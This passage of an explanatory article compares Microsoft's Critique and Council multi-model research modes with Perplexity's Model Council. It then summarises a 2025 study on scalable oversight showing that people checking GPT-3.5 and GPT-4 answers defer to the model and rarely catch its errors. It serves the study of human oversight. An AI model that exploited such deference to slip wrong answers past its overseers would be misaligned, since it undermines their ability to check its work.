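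Here too, Microsoft did not test a reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer, so the gains could come from the second pass or from a stronger reviewer. The grader, GPT-5.2, came from OpenAI, one of the two companies whose models produced the reports, and judges tend to favour answers from models that resemble them. Microsoft chose it because it was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, but it could still be biased.

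In Council, the other mode, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report at the same time. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ, and what is unique to each. Neither writing model sees the other's report, so neither can drop a correct finding because the other disagrees. According to Microsoft's help page, users can choose one report or combine the two. Microsoft published no score for this mode. As of its undated help page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, only members of an early-access programme could use Council and the new features of Researcher's automatic mode, where Critique runs.

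Perplexity had introduced a similar feature, Model Council, in February 2026. According to CIOL, it sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A fourth component resolves conflicts where it can, writes a single answer and marks the points on which the models differed. Microsoft's Council always gives users two full reports to compare, whereas Perplexity's users start from an answer that a model has already combined. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that merging answers did worse than picking one, though they tested only one merging model.

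### When a person has to judge the answer

A list of disagreements helps only if the reader weighs both sides. People, like models, are prone to confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this problem in two scalable oversight experiments with older OpenAI models. Scalable oversight is the search for ways that people or weaker models can check the work of stronger ones.

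In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options each. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer and estimated how likely it was to be right, then questioned a model freely and answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments by a model, one for each option. The paper names GPT-3.5 as the model in the conversations but in places refers to GPT-4.

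In the second study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked on 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

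| What participants had | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Study 1: conversation with the model | 69% |
| Study 1: arguments for both options, then a conversation | 73% |
| Study 2: the model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Study 2: the same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Study 2: online research only (10 people) | 73% |

In both studies, the model alone was right 75% of the time. Neither form of extra help produced a significant overall advantage. Participants in Study 1 were right 71% of the time overall, so they would have done better by accepting every answer from the model.

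When the model was wrong, participants who had read the arguments for both options did answer significantly more accurately than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs a further test, but it fits the finding that the arguments made people defer less to the model. A person who began undecided, at 50%, would have moved to about 83% in favour of the model's answer after an average conversation, but only to 74% after also reading both arguments.

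Less deference has a drawback when the model is usually right. Accuracy did not clearly fall on the questions the model got right, but participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall (a Brier score of 0.376 versus 0.329; lower is better).

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions will work less well with models that make consistent mistakes.

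Online research did not remove the deference in Study 2. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because finding support for any one of the model's claims may have made its conclusion seem more credible. The online evidence on these questions may instead have been misleading. A large group that researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer could help separate the two explanations, but the study had only ten such people.

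The suggested research questions made participants less confident in GPT-4's correct answers but not in its wrong ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants who received the suggestions did slightly worse in the first wave of the study (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants also earned $15 for each correct answer, but that wave was smaller and had different instructions.

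Earlier researchers had been more optimistic about people checking models through conversation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data that Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022 and found that participants were less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly if they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. They suggest that participants did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer more of the questions that users already can.

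Council resembles the more successful condition in Study 1 when its two models disagree, because the reader then sees a case for each answer. In Study 1, however, the researchers had a model argue for both options, so there was always an argument for the right answer. Council's models choose their own answers. If both choose the same wrong answer, the reader sees two reports supporting it and a summary that lists it as a point of agreement.
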